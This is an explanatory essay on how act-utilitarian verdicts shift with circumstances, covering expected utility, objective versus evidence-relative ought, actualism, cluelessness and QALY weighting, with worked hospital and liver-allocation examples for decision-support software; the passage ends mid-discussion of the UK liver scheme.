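# Utilitarian judgment when circumstances change, and how to build it into decision-support systems

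## Why a fixed principle gives different verdicts

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act, rule or policy depends on how much well-being it brings about. Jeremy Bentham gave it a systematic form in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. Utilitarians still disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, they agree that things are valuable because they tend to produce well-being or reduce its opposite.

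Act utilitarianism, the most direct form of utilitarianism, holds that an act is right if no available alternative produces more total well-being, counting everyone equally. Eggleston (2014) points out in *Act utilitarianism* that the view is very broad in counting everyone's well-being, near or far, now or in the remote future, but very narrow in counting nothing else. The fact that an act is a felony, disloyal, or selfishly motivated is at most a clue to its effects on well-being.

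Because of this narrowness, the theory attaches no fixed verdict to kinds of act. Peter Singer explains in *About Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, that an action's consequences vary with the circumstances, so a utilitarian applying the same principle will judge lying bad on some occasions and good on others. Anyone building software to give utilitarian advice therefore needs the advice to change when, and only when, the relevant facts change.

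### From Bentham's list to expected utility

Bentham tried to identify the relevant facts in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. Four circumstances affect how much a pleasure or pain counts for the person who has it: its intensity, duration, certainty, and propinquity (how soon it comes). Two more concern what follows. Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures, or a pain to further pains. Purity is the chance that it will not lead to sensations of the opposite kind. The seventh is extent, the number of people affected.

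He then describes how to assess an act. The assessor starts with one of the people it seems to affect most immediately, adds up the pleasures and pains it appears to produce for that person, first the initial ones and then the later ones, and strikes a balance. The assessor repeats this for everyone else whose interests are affected and sums the balances. If the total is on the side of pleasure, the act has a good tendency overall. Economists took this seriously as a scheme of measurement. Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, accepted Bentham's list as the starting point for treating pleasure and pain as magnitudes.

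The chapter has no formula for certainty, though, and a decision about the future can't do without one. The modern answer is expected utility: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on:

EU = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

A treatment that gives a patient a 50% chance of ten more years of life and a 50% chance of none has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 life-years. No patient gets exactly five more years, but the figure can be used to rank this treatment against others.

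### Two patients and one bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. In this made-up example, years of life stand in for well-being. Patient A's chance of survival is 0.8 with the bed and 0.5 without it, and Patient B's is 0.6 with the bed and 0.1 without it. If they survive, A would live 10 more years and B would live 12. The expected gain from the bed is the increase in a patient's chance of survival multiplied by the years they would live if they survived. This is 3 years for A and 6 for B, so the utilitarian choice is to give the bed to B. Then a test shows that B's chance with the bed is only 0.3. B's expected gain falls to 2.4 years, so the same principle now favors A.

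| | Patient A | Patient B before the test | Patient B after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of survival without it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Years of life if the patient survives | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected gain in life-years | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

Before the test B should get the bed, by 6.0 to 3.0. After it A should, by 3.0 to 2.4.

Comparing gains is a shortcut that gives the same result here as the full expected-utility calculation. Before the test, giving B the bed yields 0.6 × 12 for B plus 0.5 × 10 for A, who goes without, or 12.2 expected life-years in all. Giving it to A yields 0.8 × 10 plus 0.1 × 12, or 9.2. The difference is 3.0, the same as the difference between the two gains. After the test, giving B the bed yields only 8.6, while giving it to A still yields 9.2.

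On both occasions, A has a better chance of surviving with the bed than the other patient does, but A does not get it the first time. This is because A has an even chance of surviving without the bed, so the bed accounts for only 0.3 of A's 0.8.

The recommendation changed only because B's chance with the bed fell from 0.6 to 0.3. The principle and the facts about A stayed the same. B's gain equals A's when B's chance with the bed is 0.35, so a fall to 0.4 would not have changed the recommendation. At exactly 0.35 the options tie, and either choice is right under act utilitarianism.

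A rule that gives the bed to whoever arrived first ignores the test. If B arrived first, the rule happens to agree with the calculation before the test, but afterwards it still gives B the bed and loses 0.6 expected life-years. If A arrived first, the rule loses 3.0 expected life-years before the test and none afterwards. Staff can apply such a rule in seconds without estimating anything. Whether these advantages outweigh the losses is a question for rule utilitarianism, according to which right acts follow the rules whose general acceptance would bring the most well-being, and for R. M. Hare's two-level version, which reserves calculation for unusual cases.

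### Why this is not relativism

The verdict in the bed case can change from B on Monday to A on Tuesday because it depends on survival chances and years of life. These facts don't depend on who is judging, so the change is not relativism, though it can look like it. Relativism is the view that whether a moral verdict is true depends on the standards of the person or culture making it.

Verdicts must also be consistent. Philosophers of very different persuasions accept supervenience, the thesis that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) treats it as common ground. If a second hospital has one bed and two patients whose situations match those of A and B in every relevant fact, it must get the same answer. If it gets a different one, either somebody has made a mistake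 or the cases differ in some further way that somebody should be able to point to.

Act utilitarianism specifies which differences between cases are relevant, which supervenience alone does not. A fact about a case matters if it changes how some option would affect someone's well-being, and it matters in proportion to the size of that change. The patient's surname is irrelevant because it doesn't change any option's effect on well-being.

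Consistency alone would be a weak safeguard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends". This person can deceive strangers without contradiction. A hospital could likewise consistently favour the relatives of its donors. The other half of the definition, that everyone counts equally, rules this out for a utilitarian.

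### The disagreement with Dancy

Jonathan Dancy also thinks that moral verdicts are highly sensitive to circumstances, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism. In its strongest form, this is the view that there are no defensible moral principles, and in more cautious forms, that sound moral thinking doesn't depend on having any. His main argument rests on what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another.

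The standard illustration concerns belief rather than morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It now counts against "red", rather than counting weakly in favor and being outweighed by other evidence. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. An act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but it can be a protester's reason for doing it if the law interferes in matters it should not regulate.

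A utilitarian can accept nearly all of this. B's likely death without the bed counts strongly in B's favour as long as the bed would help. If the test had shown that B's chance of survival was 0.1 with or without the bed, the same prognosis would have given no reason to choose B. Severity of illness is therefore the kind of feature that Dancy describes. The utilitarian explains all this variation by one constant, which is that an increase in someone's well-being always counts in favour, and by the same amount wherever it occurs, whereas Dancy denies that morality needs any such constant.

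So holism doesn't settle the matter by itself. Critics of particularism reply that the way context switches a reason on or off may itself follow a pattern that somebody could write down. Dancy answers that even if such true principles existed, they would be "cosmic accidents". The examples about colours and unjust laws do little damage to act utilitarianism, since it doesn't give legality a constant moral weight. A damaging example would have to be one in which well-being itself counts against an act instead of for it. Pleasure in another person's pain is the obvious candidate, and many people feel that such pleasure makes things worse. A utilitarian has to insist that the pleasure counts in favour and that the pain usually outweighs it.

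Selim Berker argued in 2007, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that particularists are committed to the claim that no finite formula takes all the reasons in a situation and returns the verdict. He meant this as an objection, because he doubts that talk of a feature "counting in favour" means anything without such a formula. If the claim is true, nobody can write a program that contains the whole of moral judgment. The best substitute would be to compare new cases with earlier ones, which is how particularists say people should argue anyway. Act utilitarianism, by contrast, combines reasons by simple addition, which makes it unusually easy to program but is not evidence that it is correct.

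### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished two things a moral theory might supply. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. A decision procedure is the method a person or system uses to decide. Bales argued that the old complaint that nobody could live by act utilitarianism confuses the two.

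Bales set out the complaint at more length in a Polish-language version of the argument, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). The weaker form is that calculating takes time, so someone who stops to weigh the merits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect chosen not to rescue him. The stronger form is an infinite regress. A conscientious utilitarian who must choose between acts A and B will calculate first. But calculating is itself an act, C, which might or might not be worth doing. The agent must therefore consider whether to do A, B or C, and considering that is a fourth option, D, which raises the same problem again.

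Both forms may well succeed against the procedure of estimating and comparing consequences every time, but Bales argues that they do not count against the criterion. Acts could be right because of the well-being they produce even if calculating is often a poor way to find the right ones. He compares this to a person in a burning building who wonders whether a jump from the window would be fatal. The person would burn before working out the answer from Newton's laws, but nobody concludes from this that the laws are false or that they are no help in dealing with the physical world.

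Bentham had already conceded something similar. He wrote of his own method that "it is not to be expected that this process should be strictly pursued" before every moral judgment, but that people should keep it in view and come as close as they can. Someone can accept the utilitarian criterion without calculating the expected value of each alternative, although Brad Hooker observes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that it is natural to assume one leads to the other. Hooker thinks that people who judge by consequences should mostly decide by rules.

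A utilitarian therefore needs a way to choose between procedures. Bales suggests that rules work well if accepting them increases the number of acts that the theory counts as right. Eggleston describes a different test, under which the best procedure for a given person is the one that would produce the most well-being if that person had and used it. The second test looks better. A triage procedure might pick the right patient 99 times in 100 and make a disastrous choice the other time, while a rival picks the right one 90 times and makes only minor mistakes in the rest. Bales's test favours the first procedure, even though the second may produce more well-being.

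Software is a procedure for making decisions, not a criterion of right action. If it recommends B based on a probability estimate of 0.6 that was reasonable at the time, and B dies anyway, the death alone doesn't show that the criterion is false or that the procedure was bad. Likewise, a program's speed and consistency don't support utilitarianism.

### What the software has to know

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person or institution. In the hospital, a doctor would see "B, 6.0 against 3.0" and then decide. To produce that output on utilitarian grounds, the software needs four inputs, three of which are covered by Bentham's list.

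| Input | Bentham's circumstances | In the bed case |
|---|---|---|
| Options | None: his method assesses one act at a time | Bed to A, or bed to B |
| People affected | Extent | The two patients only |
| Probabilities | Certainty, and the chances of later effects (fecundity and purity) | Survival with and without the bed |
| Values | Intensity, duration, propinquity | Years of life, all of equal worth |

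The verdict also depends on which options are available, an input that is easy to overlook. Eggleston explains act utilitarianism by imagining an agent with seven possible acts, each leading to a different world, and ranking those worlds by their total well-being. The agent's duty is to choose the best of the seven, even if much good remains undone. Software can therefore recommend the best act only if that act is among the options it is given. If another hospital could take B tonight, the best plan may be to send B there and give A the bed, but a program given only two options will never suggest it.

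The other rows of the table are simplified too. The calculation leaves out two families and whoever needs the bed tomorrow, all of whom have a stake in the outcome. It also treats survival as all or nothing, with no allowance for pain or disability afterwards.

Another mistake about values is to assume that spreading a benefit widely is good in itself, as the old slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" suggests. Under act utilitarianism, a large benefit to one person can outweigh small benefits to many, so a program that scored options by how many patients they helped would be using a different theory. A program that uses the right theory still needs a unit of value. Doctors can estimate survival chances from records of earlier patients, but somebody has to decide whether to count years of life, and whether a year for A is worth the same as a year for B, because the records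 don't contain those answers.

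## Deciding which facts the advice should answer to

On Monday the hospital's software recommends B for the bed. On Tuesday the test shows that B's chance with the bed is only 0.3, and the recommendation switches to A. B may have been that ill all along, in which case Monday's advice was to give the bed to the patient who stood to gain less from it. Whether that was bad advice depends on whether good advice means the act that will in fact turn out best, the one that is best given the software's evidence, or the one that is best given the doctor's evidence.

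Objectivism is the view that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those nobody knows. Perspectivism, which some writers call subjectivism, is the view that it depends on the agent's beliefs or on the evidence available to the agent. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, defends the evidence version. He points out that on the belief version, people could escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence.

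Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, illustrates the disagreement with a doctor who has two pills and no time for further research. All her evidence suggests that pill A is the cure and pill B is lethal, but in fact B is the cure and A is lethal. An objectivist thinks she ought to prescribe B, because only B will save the patient. A perspectivist thinks she ought to prescribe A, because prescribing what looks like poison would be irresponsible. Both answers are attractive, and Fox expects a stalemate if people only compare intuitions. Fox and Kiesewetter both think it doesn't help to say that she ought to prescribe B in one sense of "ought" and A in another, since she still has to decide which pill to prescribe.

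### Jill and the three drugs

Frank Jackson published a more revealing case in 1991. A physician, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Some illustrative values show why she should prescribe A. Let a complete cure be worth 10, partial relief 8, no change 0 and death −1,000, and treat the relief from A as certain. Then:

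EU(A) = 8

EU(B) = EU(C) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495

Jill also knows that A is only the second-best drug for John, since one of the other two would bring 10 instead of 8, and she chooses it deliberately. The doctor with two pills at least believed that she was prescribing the best treatment.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the risk of death. If the wrong drug merely did nothing, B and C would each be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, still less than A. Drug A is the best choice because it provides most of the benefit without requiring knowledge that Jill lacks.

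The case also shows why choosing the act most likely to turn out best is a mistake. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have a 50% chance, so Jill would choose B or C and run a 50% risk of killing John. Software that ranks options by their probability of being best would make the same mistake.

### The miners

In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) used a case with the same structure and credited it to Donald Regan. Rising floodwater has trapped ten miners, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the evidence makes the two equally likely. In the version philosophers now usually discuss, the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner dies.

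| | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft is certain to save one life fewer than the best available act, but it is still the right choice by a wide margin. If the probability that the miners are in shaft A is p, blocking A saves 10 × p miners on average, which is more than the 9 saved by blocking neither only when p is above 0.9. Rescuers who are 80% sure where the miners are should therefore leave both shafts open.

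Across 100 such accidents, blocking neither shaft would save 900 of the 1,000 miners, while guessing which one to block would save about 500. But if an auditor graded each policy by how often it picked the act that turned out best, guessing would score about 50% and blocking neither would score zero. Audits of a system's advice should therefore count the lives saved, not how often the system picked the best act.

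The case also raises a logical puzzle. It seems that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. This contradicts the verdict that they ought to block neither. The argument uses modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". In 2010, Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane responded by giving up that rule for ordinary "if" sentences.

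Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, offers a less drastic solution. He denies that the rescuers ought to block shaft A if the miners are there. Rescuers who guess right and save all ten still act wrongly, he argues, because they expose the miners to an irresponsible risk. He accepts instead that blocking A would be the best thing to happen if the miners are in A. Schwarz instead ties each "ought" to a body of information. The rescuers ought to block, say, shaft A relative to the facts, but neither shaft relative to what they know.

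A rule-based program might store "if the miners are in A, block A" and "if they are in B, block B" as instructions, along with the fact that the miners are in A or B. It could then wrongly derive an instruction to block a shaft. If it stores the same sentences as claims about outcomes, it can weigh those outcomes by probability and get the right answer.

### What objectivists reply

Objectivists don't want Jill to gamble. Their usual reply, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, separates what people ought to do from what they deserve blame for. Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure, but we would rightly blame her for trying to pick it, because she would be risking John's life to clear up a skin complaint. Parfit uses the same distinction for an act that was wrong but blameless. Utilitarians can hold that Hitler's parents acted wrongly, in the objective sense, by having him. This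 only means that having him would have been wrong if they had known what would follow, and they don't deserve blame.

Kiesewetter objects that this leaves Jill without guidance. Objectivists used to assume that people could act on their justified beliefs about what they objectively ought to do, even if those beliefs sometimes turned out false. Jill can't, because she knows that A is not what she objectively ought to give. If she is rational and intends to do what she believes she ought to do, she will even intend *not* to give A. Fox goes further, arguing that no moral theory could correctly guide anyone if objectivism were true. That argument depends on a more disputable assumption, that objectivism about what to do implies objectivism about what to believe.

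Objectivism still has some support. Andrić compares the miners case with that of Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid doing either. Oedipus concludes that he acted wrongly when he learns the truth, but rescuers who left both shafts open don't conclude that they acted wrongly when they later learn where the miners were. Andrić notes this tension but doesn't try to resolve it. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends objectivism and also discusses ecumenism, a third view on which both the facts and the agent's evidence help determine whether an act is wrong.

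The dispute matters less to a builder than to a philosopher, because a program can use only the facts it has. An objectivist and a perspectivist would both want Jill's software to display "drug A", though they would disagree about whether giving A is what she ought to do or only what she could reasonably do. Similarly, Parfit, who defends act consequentialism, calls objective rightness the theory's ideal but thinks that when we decide what to do, we should aim at the act with the greatest expected goodness.

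However, expected utility doesn't make the theory easy to apply. Fred Feldman uses Jill's case to argue that utilitarians worried about impracticality should not turn to expected utility for help. Jill has three options and odds of exactly one half, but few real decisions are that simple. Someone who can't tell which act will be best often can't supply the probabilities either.

### When the adviser knows more

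The choice between the software's evidence and the user's is harder. Suppose a colleague of Jill's knows that C is the cure. If Jill asks what to do, the colleague's only good advice is that she ought to give C. But on Jill's evidence, she ought to give A, so perspectivism seems to imply that the colleague's advice is false.

Pruss (2011) describes the same problem in the miners case, presenting it as Kolodny and MacFarlane's main argument against subjectivism. A rescuer wants to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser is disagreeing with the rescuer, which is hard to explain if each of them is only reporting what their own evidence supports.

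In Kiesewetter's solution, what people ought to do depends on the evidence they will have when they act, not the evidence they have when somebody makes the judgment. By the time Jill chooses a drug, her colleague will have told her about C. "You ought to give C" is therefore true when the colleague says it, partly because saying it gives Jill the evidence that makes it true. If the information doesn't reach Jill, the view gives a different result.

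| Situation | What Jill ought to give, according to Kiesewetter |
|---|---|
| The colleague tells her, and Jill has no good reason for distrust | C, even if she does distrust the colleague |
| The colleague tells her, but Jill has good reason for distrust | A |
| The colleague is out of earshot | A |
| The colleague knows but keeps silent | A |

Kolodny and MacFarlane find it natural for an adviser whom Jill can't hear to keep insisting that she ought to give C. Kiesewetter replies that, on reflection, the adviser should regret being out of earshot but agree that anything except A would be too risky for her. This seems right, and it also shows what is wrong with the silent colleague, who ought to tell Jill about C. Telling her that she ought to give A would be true but misleading, because it would suggest that the choice of A rested on the best information available to her.

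The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose the software has B's test result and the doctor is still working from 0.6. If the screen shows only "A", the doctor, who calculates 6.0 for B and 3.0 for A, has some reason to think the program has made a mistake. If it shows "A, because B's chance with the bed is now 0.3", the doctor has the new evidence too, and the disagreement disappears. Information can also go from the doctor to the software, since the doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that nobody has entered in the record.

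So the most sensible standard for the software is the act that is best given all the evidence it and the doctor can share before the decision. Whether to delay the decision to gather more evidence is a separate calculation. A system that doesn't show its reasons does badly by this standard even when its recommendations are correct, because the doctor can only trust it blindly or ignore it.

### Whether the user will follow through

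Advice also depends on an assumption about what the user will do next. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before an important job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to do the review, but if she agrees, she won't do it.

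Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. They agree about what she can do but disagree about whether she should treat her own future failure as a fact to plan around.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can lead to the worst result. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilists say she should, the student ends up with nothing, and possibilism would give the same verdict if the consequences were far worse. A friend who knew her habits would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this, because on their view the best advice is sometimes false about what a person ought to do. Fred Feldman, who defends possibilism, gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is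 told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, though that is what he ought to do.

This is a serious drawback in a decision-support system. A doctor who discovered that the software recommends whatever will produce the best reaction, rather than what it calculates to be best, would have good reason to discount everything it displays.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being unreliable. It can also produce duties that nobody can fulfil at the same time. Saying no is better than saying yes, because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed, but saying yes and then writing it is better than saying no. So it seems that she ought to decline and also ought to agree and write. Jackson and Pargetter answer, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that if she did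 agree and write, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write, and the reason for declining would vanish. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as also holding that which options are relevant depends on exactly which question we are asking.

This may avoid a contradiction in the theory, but it doesn't help Procrastinate much. If she asks the software whether to agree, the answer is no, but if she asks whether to agree and write the review, the answer is yes.

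Expected utility allows for a position in between. Suppose the first-rate offer is worth 10, the second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. If the probability that Procrastinate will do the review after agreeing is q, then agreeing has an expected value of 10 × q, and she should agree only if q is above 0.6. This is closer to actualism, because it takes her likely behavior as given. But software that estimates q from her record may keep advising her to decline, so she would never get the chance to improve that record.

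Possibilists can reduce this danger by separating what people ought to do unconditionally from what they ought to do given that they won't do the best thing. The software could advise Procrastinate to agree and do the review, and to decline if she isn't going to do it. It could also look for another option that would make her more likely to follow through, such as reading the paper with the student that afternoon.

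In the bed case, B's 0.6 might depend on treatment given every few hours through the night. If a different team is on duty and won't give it, actualists and possibilists agree that the doctor should use the lower chance, because what other people will do is part of the doctor's circumstances. If that chance is below 0.35, A should get the bed. If the same doctor is on duty and won't bother, actualists would still use the lower chance and possibilists would not. So a builder has to decide whether the software is advising one doctor or the whole hospital. If it is advising the hospital, the night team's failure is the hospital's own, and the possibilist's complaint about making excuses applies to the hospital too.

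### Consequences nobody can foresee

The calculations so far have stopped at a patient's death or a student's job offer, but act utilitarianism counts consequences for as long as they last. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves its followers with almost no basis for deciding what to do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) outline his argument. Some acts are identity-affecting, meaning they change which people will ever exist, and these acts usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are clearly identity-affecting, and a great many trivial acts help to cause others that are. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean" compared with those we can't.

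Saving a life can affect people centuries later, because the person saved may have descendants. A doctor who saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago did what seemed clearly good, but the woman might have been an ancestor of Hitler. Driving to work can have similar effects, because it can delay other people and so change when some of them conceive a child.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the long-run effects of giving the bed to B will be either 100,000 life-years better or 100,000 life-years worse than those of giving it to A, and that the two are equally likely. On Monday's figures B is ahead by 3.0 life-years. Which choice will in fact turn out best is now a coin toss, and the 3.0 makes no difference to it. But the expected difference between the options is unchanged:

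0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × (−100,000) + 3.0 = 3.0

This is the simplest reply to Lenman. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as his article, argues that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary expected-value verdicts. It adds that the question of what matters comes before whether we can reliably track it.

The result depends on the two figures of 0.5, however. If the odds were 0.5001 to 0.4999 against B, the long-run effects would count against B by 20 expected life-years, and the total would be −17. The reply needs a principle of indifference, which tells us to treat unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend this principle independently, but argues that practical rationality can't do without it, so giving it up would mean abandoning much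 more than consequentialism. This is persuasive as far as it goes, since somebody choosing a career for purely selfish reasons can't foresee most of the results either. Dorsey (2012) also argues, in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world.

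Hilary Greaves separated two problems in *Cluelessness* (2016). In simple cases, we have no evidence about which way the distant effects will go. For every story in which saving one person leads to a disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which saving another does, so Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat the two as equally likely. In complex cases, we have evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. For example, a charity that saves children's lives may affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Assuming these effects cancel would be arbitrary.

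If the defensible probabilities in the bed case ranged from 0.4999 to 0.5001, the total would range from −17 to +23, and expected utility would not rank the two patients. Greaves regards complex cluelessness as a real problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) thinks objective consequentialism has a worse problem than ignorance of consequences. Comparing the consequences of two acts requires a fact about what would have happened, perhaps to the end of history, if the agent had done the other thing, and Hájek doubts that there generally is such a fact.

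The meaning of good advice affects the choice of a horizon, which is how far into the future the system counts consequences. If good advice means the act with the highest expected utility, and the distant effects are a simple case, the software can stop counting without loss once its evidence no longer distinguishes between the options, because later effects add the same expected amount to each. If good advice meant the act that will in fact turn out best, no cut-off would be safe and the software could hardly recommend anything.

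For a single intensive-care bed, the evidence about effects probably runs out around the end of the patients' lives, after allowing for effects on their families. A health service deciding whether to fund a vaccination program has evidence about effects much further ahead, and some of it may conflict. If the builder picks a short horizon for that decision because the later effects are hard to weigh, the software treats the options' later effects as equal without any reason to think they are. A horizon that ends before the evidence runs out can also change which patients get treated, a problem that has come up in the UK's scheme for offering livers.

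## Choosing the measure of benefit: the UK liver scheme

We have so far measured benefit in the bed case in years of life. Choosing a different measure can give the bed to the other patient.

### Lives, years and quality

The simplest measure is lives saved. On Monday's figures, the bed raises A's chance of survival by 0.3 and B's by 0.5, so B should get it. After the test, B's increase is only 0.2, so A should get it. Counting life-years led to the same choices, but only because A and B could expect a similar number of years. If B could expect 5 years instead of 12, B's gain on Monday would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 life-years against A's 3.0. A should then get the bed if we count life-years, even though B should still get it if we count lives.

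A utilitarian cares about well-being, and counting years of life comes closer to measuring it than counting lives, since a person who lives longer usually has more of it. But a year in constant pain seems to contain less well-being than a year in good health. Health economists therefore often use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which multiplies each year by a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than being dead. One way to find a weight is to ask people how much life they would give up to be rid of a condition. Someone who values 8 years in full health as much as 10 years with the condition gives it a weight of 0.8.

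Suppose, again for illustration, that A would live at a quality of 0.9 and B at 0.4. On Monday's figures:

A: 3.0 × 0.9 = 2.7

B: 6.0 × 0.4 = 2.4

A now gets the bed before any test result has arrived. The patients' chances of survival are the same as before, and only the unit of measurement has changed. The verdict depends on B's weight being below 0.45, and probably no one can measure a weight that precisely.

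The weights also depend on which theory of well-being one accepts. Asking people what they would trade measures their preferences. If well-being is pleasure, surveys should ask how patients feel from day to day, and if it is a list of goods, they should ask what patients can do and whom they have around them. The answers can differ a lot. A woman paralysed for ten years may be as cheerful as she was before and still say she would give up several years of life to walk again.

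Comparing well-being between two people is harder still. The trade-off question compares a person's years in one state with the same person's years in another, so it can't show that a healthy year is as good for A as for B. By convention, each counts as 1 QALY. An act utilitarian with perfect information would count A's years for more if A were happier. Without that information, the convention does little harm, and it means the hospital doesn't have to rank patients by temperament.

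### The disability objection

Suppose B's weight is 0.4 because of a long-standing disability that is unrelated to the present illness and that treatment will not change. Weighting by quality then gives the bed to A instead of B because B is disabled. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues mention lower priority for disabled people as a side effect of quality adjustment in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Philosophers call this complaint double jeopardy, because B had the bad luck to be disabled and now has a worse chance of treatment as a result. B can add that these 12 years are all B has, and that losing them would be as total a loss for B as death would be for A.

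Another problem is that the weights depend on who sets them. People without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than people who live with it do. If 0.4 is a guess by healthy people and B would say 0.8, then B's gain is 4.8 and B keeps the bed.

A utilitarian can reply that the weight measures the quality of B's years, not B's importance, since a given amount of well-being counts equally whoever has it. This is true but unlikely to reassure B. A better reply is that the objection also undermines the case for curing the disability. If a year with the disability is as good as a year without it, a cure does no good and a health service has no reason to pay for one. A higher weight therefore strengthens B's claim to the bed but weakens B's claim to a cure. At a weight of 0.4, a cure adds 0.6 of a QALY per year, but at B's own rating of 0.8 it adds only 0.2.

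A hospital could avoid this by using quality weights to compare treatments for one patient and ignoring them when it chooses between patients. It would then count the gains as 6.0 for B and 3.0 for A while still valuing a cure. This seems the most defensible policy in practice, but an act utilitarian would object that it can ignore a real benefit. If a treatment would save one patient's life and end her chronic pain, but would save another's life and leave him in pain, the policy scores the two as equal. The act utilitarian might still accept the policy if disabled people would avoid or fear hospitals that they knew gave them lower scores, because those effects count too. Someone who objects on grounds of equality will think that B's claim shouldn't depend on the size of those effects.

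### Whose benefit

Act utilitarianism also counts everyone the two patients would later help or harm. If A were a surgeon, A's future patients would be a reason to save A. Few people want hospitals to choose patients this way. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked 172 UK adults which predictions should affect who gets a donated liver.

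| Prediction about the patient | Share who thought it should count |
|---|---|
| More likely to take the medication | 78.6% |
| Likely to drink less alcohol | 76.5% |
| Less likely to commit crimes | 24.7% |
| Likely to contribute more to society | 21.2% |

Most respondents accepted predictions about whether the transplant would work for the recipient but rejected predictions about what the recipient would do for other people. The gap in support is wide, though the sample is small. A system that follows their view and counts only the patients' own benefit departs from act utilitarianism.

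Even when only the patient's own benefit counts, people care why a transplant might fail. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues imagine two patients who both have twice the average risk of rejecting a new liver, one because of an immune condition and the other because of a tendency to miss medication. In the survey, 91.9% of respondents accepted giving a patient lower priority based on a prediction that did not involve behaviour, and 69.8% accepted it when the patient was predicted not to take medication. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues find no ethical difference between the two kinds of prediction, and they doubt that software can always separate them. Hepatitis C status, which the UK's liver formula uses, may indicate a biological risk, but it may also indicate that someone injects drugs.

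### Need, utility or benefit

The designers of the UK's liver scheme had to settle most of these questions. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS considered three goals. Need gives priority to the sickest patients, utility to those who would live longest after a transplant, and benefit to those whose lives the transplant would extend the most.

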